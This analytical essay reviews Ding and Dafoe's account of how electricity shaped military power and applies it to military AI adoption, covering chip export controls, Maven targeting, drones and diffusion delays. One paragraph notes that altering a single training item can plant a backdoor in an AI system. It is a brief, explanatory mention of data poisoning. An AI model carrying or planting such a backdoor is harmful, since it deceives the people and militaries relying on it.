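Shortly before the First World War, civilian employers in the United States paid a good electrician about $100 a month, while the army paid its electrician-sergeants, who had similar skills, about $40. Fiske complained that most of the navy's best electricians had left for colleges and companies. Ding and Dafoe take this as evidence that the armed forces depended on civilian industry. It also shows that a strong industry can make it harder for the armed forces to keep skilled people in peacetime, because it bids up their wages. But industry can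 supply skilled people in wartime. Eugene Griffin, a vice-president of General Electric, formed a volunteer corps of a thousand engineers for the war with Spain in 1898.

Until 1898 the US Army preferred direct current for all its electrical projects, although civilian industry was moving to alternating current. Separate direct-current systems for military posts became expensive, and the army eventually had to adopt the civilian standard in its coastal forts.

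Yet the Royal Navy kept direct current and remained a leading navy. It considered alternating current after the First World War and again in the early 1930s, and according to MacLaren rejected it both times. A fort can connect to the local power company, but a ship has to generate its own electricity, so the civilian standard mattered less at sea.

British warships were not especially electrified either. In 1901 the Admiralty told an MP in Parliament that hydraulic power worked the navy's heavy gun turrets and that it still preferred this to electricity (Hansard 1901). According to Maber, the generators on Britain's *Bellerophon* of 1909 had a capacity of 600 kilowatts, compared with 1,280 on Germany's *Nassau* of the same year and 1,200 on an Austro-Hungarian battleship of 1910.

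Austria-Hungary was much poorer than Britain, so the strength of civilian industry does not easily explain these figures. Maber's explanation is that the British navy was used to hydraulic machinery and firmly believed electric motors were unreliable. This is closer to Horowitz's emphasis on organisations. However, generating capacity is not the same as fighting power, and Britain did very well in radio and fire control, the areas Ding and Dafoe stress.

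To find evidence that Britain depended on civilian electricians, Ding and Dafoe also searched the records of a Middlesex tribunal that heard more than 8,000 appeals against conscription between 1916 and 1918. The *Supplementary Appendix* reports that a search by occupation found 58 cases with the word "electrical", eight with "chemical", seven with "steel" and none with "submarine". The records are an ingenious source, but the counts are hard to interpret. Middlesex was not a centre of steelmaking, a steelworker might have called himself a furnaceman, and hardly anyone would give "submarine" as part of a job title.

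### Russia at Tannenberg and under the sea

Russia had some early successes with electricity. Its electric mines damaged two British ships in the Crimean War, and in 1877 Japan sent a delegation to learn from Russian mine experts. In 1904 the Russians jammed the radios of Japanese battleships, the first use of electronic warfare. The Russian military also paid for research, trained scientists and subsidised domestic industry.

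But Russia's civilian electrical sector was weak. The country did not reach Britain's 1910 level of electricity production per person until 1930. It had no leading electrical companies and relied on foreign ones for high-voltage transformers and measuring instruments. When the First World War cut off these imports, Russian factories could not replace them.

The Germans captured about 100,000 Russian soldiers at Tannenberg in 1914. Back and Thompson, whose history of military communication Ding and Dafoe quote, attribute the Russian defeat largely to an almost total lack of signal communication. One of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines. The Russians also lacked the training to encrypt their messages properly, so the Germans knew the Russians' marching orders.

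Russia's weak industry partly explains these shortages, but poor planning would have produced much the same result. One army had only 25 telephones, though Russia could have imported more before the war, and encrypting messages requires trained clerks more than electrical factories.

Ding and Dafoe use submarines to rule out this sort of general explanation. Russia had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, and in 1912 it launched the first submarine that could lay mines. They rate Russia's best classes as equal to foreign boats. In the Baltic, its Bars class sank eight merchant ships in 1916–17, while British submarines sank 15 there in total. Russian submarines sank or captured another 25 ships in the Black Sea.

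Ding and Dafoe conclude that Russia was closer to Britain in submarines than in electricity. This is hard to check because the two gaps have no common unit. Russia was far behind in number of boats, with 16 diesel-electric submarines in 1913 to Britain's 77, according to the *Supplementary Appendix*. The Baltic sinkings are little evidence of quality unless one also knows how many boats each side had there and how long they spent at sea.

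Another problem with the comparison is that the main evidence of Russia's electrical failure comes from its army, while the evidence on submarines comes from its navy, which may simply have been better run. Ding and Dafoe partly address this in the preprint, where they note that reliance on German wireless equipment also hampered the Russian navy in the war with Japan.

A footnote in the published paper raises a more serious difficulty. One of the main weaknesses of Russian submarines was their dependence on diesel-electric engines from Germany, which stopped arriving when the two countries went to war. Ding and Dafoe link this to Russia's weakness in electrification, which fits their claim that a poor electrical industry hurts many parts of a military at once. But it makes the submarine a poor control. The comparison was supposed to show how Russia did with a technology that did not need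 a broad industrial base, yet Russian submarines depended on foreign suppliers, as Russian electrical equipment did. General industrial backwardness therefore remains a possible explanation for Russia's problems with both.

Even if Russia's weak industry did hold it back, a strong industry may not be enough. Germany was a leader in electrical manufacturing, yet its armed services failed to share their early work on radar. The US Navy took 15 years to accept radio, although the country had excellent electrical companies. Neither case refutes Ding and Dafoe, who say only that a strong industrial base puts a military in a better position. But both suggest that the organisation of armed forces determines how much they do with a new technology, within the limits set by industry.

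Ding and Dafoe acknowledge the limits of a single case and call their article a building block for further study. The most useful additions would be countries with strong industry but weak military organisation, or the reverse. Russia was weak in both, at least on land, so its failure at Tannenberg cannot show which mattered more.

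## What the two frameworks say about AI, and how that compares with events up to 2026

Ding and Dafoe end *The Logic of Strategic Assets* by applying their three logics to AI. They consider all three relevant but give most weight to the infrastructure-strategic logic. They expect private investors to put too little money into AI because its benefits will be widespread and slow to arrive. They cite Vernon Ruttan's study of six general-purpose technologies, which found that large, long-term government investment was necessary to speed up their commercial development.

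So far, investors have been willing to pay for AI models. Companies such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta are investing more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. They suggest companies may spend this much partly for fear of falling behind a competitor. That fear can outweigh the usual reason for investing too little.

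The shortages are in the resources and procedures that have to change for the Pentagon to use AI models. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that the Pentagon lacks engineers, computing power, usable data, ways of testing models and a quick route to security approval. Testing resembles the radar research that a navy neglects, because a thorough test of a model would help every service that might use it, but whoever paid for the test would get only a fraction of the benefit. The Pentagon relies on vendors to assess their own products, and in May 2025 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's operational testing office roughly in half.

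How long an early lead lasts depends on the application. Companies like Facebook and Amazon can extend an early lead by using customers' data to improve their models, which attracts more customers and more data. Ding and Dafoe doubt that a leading army could keep such a lead in image recognition for reconnaissance or in supply planning, because it would be building directly on open civilian research. They expect leads to last longer in advanced weapons, where engineers have to fit AI into a complicated machine. The leading AI companies have since become more secretive and hold back some of their strongest models, so a lead in the simpler military applications might now last longer than Ding and Dafoe expected.

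Ding and Dafoe think the dependency-strategic logic gets too much attention, perhaps because scholars of economic statecraft write mostly about sanctions and trade restrictions. Most of that attention goes to foreign suppliers, but in 2026 the Pentagon had a dependency problem at home because it had authorised only one vendor's frontier models (the most capable kind) for its most highly classified networks. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon raised the number of authorised vendors to eight on 1 May, after the American company Anthropic insisted on limits to using its model Claude for fully autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance. Finding other vendors was much easier than replacing the rayon yarn from Avtex, which suggests that a single company's model is not very dependency-strategic.

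Ding and Dafoe briefly describe a fourth, "poisoned-chalice" logic, in which an enemy tampers with a supply instead of cutting it off. They note that an attacker who changes a single item in a training dataset can plant a backdoor in the resulting AI system. Having eight vendors makes a military less vulnerable to losing one, but it also gives an attacker more suppliers to target.

### Chip controls and lost sales

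Ding and Dafoe use chip-making equipment to show how the logics can conflict. American companies had about half the world market, so the United States could pressure China by restricting sales. But the industry is also strategic in the cumulative sense, because sales pay for the research behind the next generation of machines. If American companies stopped selling to China, European and Japanese competitors could take the business.

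Suppose an American toolmaker sells £10 billion of equipment a year, 30 percent of it to China, and spends 15 percent of its revenue on research. Losing the Chinese sales would cut its research budget by £450 million. If a Japanese competitor won all those sales and spent the same share on research, its budget would grow by the same amount, shifting the difference between the two research budgets by £900 million a year in the competitor's favour.

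The United States introduced broad export controls on chips and chip-making equipment in October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands restricted their own equipment exports in 2023. The Japanese and Dutch restrictions made it harder for companies in those countries to replace American suppliers, which reduced the danger that Ding and Dafoe described. Some of the danger remained because Chinese toolmakers now had customers who could no longer buy the best foreign machines.

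American controls have since moved from machines and chips to the use of chips. Chinese AI companies had been renting computing power from data centres abroad, which let them use advanced Nvidia chips without importing them. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026).

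Rented chips give a government more leverage than exported ones, because a data centre operator can end a rental contract at once, but a seller cannot switch off a chip it has already sold. That leverage lasts only while the customer keeps renting. A country that loses access has a strong reason to build its own supply, and the American companies lose the revenue.

Russell and McGravey argued in 2025 that oil is a better comparison for AI than nuclear weapons. The three logics partly support this, because they all apply to oil, and a policy that exploits one can do damage under another. The comparison works better for chips than for models, because people can copy models.

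### Three expectations about AI in war

At the end of *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe argue that writers on AI and war pay too much attention to autonomous weapons. They expect larger effects in communications, intelligence, logistics, decision support (tools that help commanders choose what to do) and factories that use AI to produce equipment more efficiently, though they expect these effects to take decades. They think armed forces will gain most if they can draw on a wide pool of AI engineers, because adapting general models to many military tasks takes far more people than a few star researchers.

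The American air campaign against Iran fits the expectation about intelligence and decision support fairly well. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, describes the role of Maven, a system that helps staff find and rank targets. According to an American intelligence official, computer vision raised the number of targets staff could process each day from fewer than 100 to 1,000, and adding Claude raised it to 5,000. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days.

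These figures measure volume, but military effectiveness also depends on identifying targets correctly. Kane and Chaudhry report that in 2024 tests, Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. The Pentagon has published no newer results. If those rates still held, analysts making 100 identifications would get 84 right and 16 wrong, while Maven making 5,000 would get 3,000 right and 2,000 wrong. Steckler adds that the faster strikes in Iran have not led to strategic success.

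Ukraine fits Ding and Dafoe's argument less well, because AI has made one particular weapon much more effective there. Steckler cites a 2025 report that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, although the strikes were still imprecise. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army would need to launch fewer than two drones to get one through, down from about seven. One Ukrainian company sells a guidance module for $300. But every drone still needs at least one human pilot, so these drones are some way from being the autonomous weapons that Ding and Dafoe thought were getting too much attention.

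### Where the 2050s come from

Deep learning, the method behind most of today's AI, had its breakthroughs in the early 2010s. Ding and Dafoe add the roughly four decades that electricity took and conclude that AI's full military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. They contrast this with influential articles from 2017 and 2018 that expected AI to transform military power within ten to twenty years, or between about 2027 and 2038.

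The answer depends heavily on which delay one adds. American factories took roughly four decades to benefit from electricity. By Ding and Dafoe's dates, military electrification took about 75 years, from the dynamo of 1866 to the Second World War, which would put the AI equivalent in the late 2080s. Naval radio became widespread 26 years after Hertz's demonstration, a delay that would give 2038.

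Ding and Dafoe also acknowledge that such delays have been getting shorter. If AI's delay were half as long as electricity's, their date would be 2032, in the middle of the range they criticise. They point out that some AI systems can act autonomously, unlike anything in the history of electricity, and that military competition may work differently now. Their date is therefore more useful as a warning against confusing rapid progress with rapid adoption than as a forecast.

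### Why the US military is slow

The best recent evidence for a long delay comes from Steckler, a former Army aviation officer who interviewed officials, engineers and Ukrainian soldiers. Steckler builds on Ding's work on diffusion and uses autonomous drones as a case study of eight barriers to military AI: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration and human oversight.

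The Army's culture slowed its adoption of drones long before they had much autonomy. In 2006, an Army brigade in Iraq paired drones with Apache helicopters. Its commander recalls that missions succeeded up to 95 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent when either operated alone. But the Army went on treating drones as accessories for helicopter pilots. In 2014 it began pairing Apaches with the ageing Shadow drone, and continued until 2025 even though some units were leaving their Shadows behind when they went to war. This history fits Horowitz's emphasis on organisation better than Ding and Dafoe's emphasis on industry.

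Industry matters more when the military wants large numbers of drones. In 2023 the Pentagon launched the Replicator programme to field several thousand autonomous systems within two years, but by August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds. The United States relies on China for drone batteries and rare earth minerals, yet American rules limit the use of Chinese components in weapons. Steckler quotes one drone manufacturer who calls building drones in the United States "literally 100 times more expensive".

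The military can also move quickly. The small company SpektreWorks won a $30 million contract in summer 2025 for a cheap attack drone called LUCAS, which was flying in combat less than a year later. Engineers had copied it from Iran's Shahed drone, so they already knew the design worked.

Steckler looked for barriers, and a study that does so is bound to find some. It cannot show whether AI is spreading more slowly than earlier technologies did, or how many years each barrier delays adoption. But its examples make it hard to believe that a military will adopt a technology soon after it starts to work.

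### Does software escape the delay?

An army can copy software without building a factory, so drones may be a poor guide to the rest of AI. AI models are also improving very fast. METR, an organisation that tests them, measures the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Sarma and colleagues, this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, which is roughly threefold growth per year. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth per year.

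Cyber operations are the clearest military example. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start.

Results like these show what a model can do, but a military still has to approve it, connect it to its own systems and persuade people to use it. The Pentagon now requires its staff to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of release, but Kane and Chaudhry report that security approval for a single system can take 12 to 18 months. At METR's latest rate, the length of task the best models can complete would grow between tenfold and 32-fold in that time. The Pentagon also missed its own July 2026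 deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects.

A lack of trust can also delay the use of software. A defence official told Steckler that in 2024, when the US Navy was fighting Houthi forces from Yemen, a warship captain delayed installing an AI update because of uncertainty about using it in combat.

The use of Claude in Maven shows that software can spread faster when it is added to an existing system. The Pentagon had been developing Maven since 2017, and its users already worked at computers. Cyber units may also avoid most of the delay, because they work mainly with software and a small team could adopt a new tool without retraining the rest of the armed forces. Some uses could spread early even if the overall transformation is slow, as searchlights spread through the Royal Navy long before radio did.

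### Could AI speed up its own adoption?

Sarma and colleagues describe an argument that AI could spread rapidly because it might solve the problems that slow its own adoption. A sufficiently capable AI system might reorganise an office, write the software that connects it to old databases and train the staff, whereas an electric motor could not redesign the factory around it. If AI can do this, the history of electricity may be a poor guide to the pace of AI adoption.

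For this to remove the delay, AI must be able to do the work of reorganising, which looks increasingly likely. Organisations must also let it do that work, which is more doubtful in a military, where commanders are responsible for the use of force and many rules exist because earlier equipment killed the people using it. The steps that AI cannot speed up must also add little delay. A battery factory, for example, still takes time to build even if software helps to design it.

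Sarma and colleagues also present the opposing view that regulation, liability, public resistance and the need for physical infrastructure will slow adoption however capable AI becomes. The evidence so far supports both sides. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but research on the Danish labour market found hardly any effect up to early 2024. Supporters of rapid diffusion reply that such early figures are a poor guide to the effects of far more capable systems. One would also expect little early effect from a general-purpose technology whose effects take a long time to appear.

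### The argument for a sudden advantage

A more radical possibility is that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, could give one country a decisive military advantage before the technology spread widely. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) set out what this would require. They accept the assumption only for the sake of argument, to show that if it were true, a race to superintelligence would be extremely dangerous.

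With one step that they leave mostly implicit (the second), the argument has four premises:

1. AI produces an extremely rapid leap in capability, which rivals cannot match as it happens.
2. The leading country turns this leap into military power before the others catch up.
3. That power can defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent.
4. Rivals do not stop the project or steal its results in time.

The leap might come from AI systems that do AI research and help build their successors. Sarma and colleagues report that some experts think this could compress years of progress into months, while others expect steadier improvement or lasting shortages of hardware, data and ideas. METR's latest figures make very fast progress more plausible, but other countries can still see the trend.

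Ding and Dafoe's work bears mainly on the second premise. A laboratory could make a great discovery while its country's armed forces still had the same ships, procurement rules and training. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites sceptics who make a similar point about procurement and production. But the objection is weaker for an attack that needs only software, since a country could carry one out without changing most of its forces.

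To defeat a nuclear deterrent, a country would have to find and destroy an enemy's submarines and mobile launchers, or build a missile defence that let almost nothing through. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts fear AI could do this, while the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would thwart even a superintelligence. Rivals might also steal the technology or attack the data centres, although attacking a nuclear power would be very risky. A government that feared losing its deterrent, even mistakenly, could be quicker to strike in a crisis.

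If each premise had a 60 percent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all of them are true would be about 13 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show how someone can think Ding and Dafoe are probably right about AI and still worry a great deal about the exception. AI would then resemble nuclear weapons more than electricity, and the cumulative-strategic logic would matter most.

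Katzke and Futerman do not dispute Ding and Dafoe's account, and they cite *Engines of Power* when they argue that other countries could probably keep up if AI spreads gradually. But Ding and Dafoe think a gradual transformation can still leave countries with weak industries far behind.

### Does competition force countries to adopt AI?

Dafoe, who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, gave a broader account of technological change in a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He said that technology opens a door and that military and economic competition "forces us through". A country can ignore a useful technology for a time, but if a rival adopts it, the country will eventually face pressure to do the same.

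In Dafoe's main example, competition decided the direction of change, but adoption was very slow. Japan's rulers gave up firearms and largely kept the outside world away for around 200 years, so they faced little foreign competition. In 1853 an American naval commander, Matthew Perry, arrived with steamships and cannon that Japan could not match. Fifteen years of upheaval followed, and Japan needed several more decades to build industries, train people and become a leading military power.

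So Dafoe's view is compatible with slow diffusion, but it implies that the delay depends on how threatened a country feels. Until they risked losing more territory, Ukrainian leaders resisted the small drones that their army now relies on. Steckler expects that a total war with an adversary like China would lower most of the American barriers too. Some would probably disappear, but others, such as the shortage of components, would remain. A country that waited for such a war before adapting might start too late.

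### Copied models, scarce chips

The case for a levelling effect is stronger for AI models than it was for electrical equipment because of distillation, in which a developer collects a stronger model's answers to many questions and trains another model to imitate them. This costs far less than repeating the original research. The best models that anyone can download are now Chinese and are only months behind the strongest American ones. It is hard to know how much of this is due to distillation, but the technique makes AI less strategic by Ding and Dafoe's formula, because some of the benefit of one country's research goes to its rivals.

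A developer that has copied a model still needs chips to run it and to train the next one. The Chinese AI company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to Nvidia chips abroad, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026). Armed forces that want AI in every headquarters will also need a lot of computing power. Steckler reports that Ukraine's network of data centres and front-line computers is already under strain.

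Armed forces also need engineers, and distillation does not provide them. American companies make the strongest models, but the Pentagon has too few machine-learning engineers, and a new one can wait most of a year for a security clearance. Soldiers who go through the Army's AI scholar programme have had worse promotion prospects than the Army as a whole. In 2023, Ding and Dafoe described the links between China's armed forces and its civilian information technology industry as weak. Neither country can therefore count on its companies' skills reaching its soldiers.

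The two countries are also strong in different parts of the industrial base. Chinese companies supply more than 80 percent of the world's commercial drones and 90 percent of those in the United States. If armed forces gain most from the industries they can draw on, a gradual transformation could favour the United States in AI software and China in the machines that use it.
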